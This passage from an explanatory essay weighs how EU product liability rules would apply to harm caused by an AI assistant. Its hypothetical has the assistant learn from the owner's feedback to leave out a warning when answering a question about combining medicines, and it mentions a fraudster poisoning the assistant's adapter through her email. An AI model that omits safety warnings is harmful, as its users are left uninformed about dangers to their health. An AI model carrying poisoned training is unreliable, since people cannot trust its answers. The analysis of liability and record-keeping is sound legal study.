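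The directive wouldn't cover the agency's €60,000. Only people can claim, not companies, and the damage must be an injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, or the loss of private property or data, so a purely financial loss doesn't qualify. Suppose instead that the owner asks whether she can take two medicines together, and the assistant leaves out a warning, as it has learned to do. If she ends up in the hospital, she might have a claim against the company. The company could reply that medical advice is information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. That argument seems weaker when the fault lies in how the software learned, but the directive doesn't settle the point.

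The company might also blame her feedback, since a court can reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. But cutting warnings from business letters is hardly careless, especially if nobody had told her it would affect medical answers. If a fraudster had poisoned the adapter through her email, the fraudster's part in the harm would not by itself reduce the company's liability to her.

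She might not have to explain what the adapter had learned. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, they can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. A company could therefore defend itself better if it could replay the conversation, which gives it some reason to pay for the records that Qiu recommends.

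For the contract, the owner would have to rely on her agreement with the company and on national law. AI companies' terms commonly limit what a business customer can recover and warn users to check the output, so she would probably bear most of the €60,000 herself.
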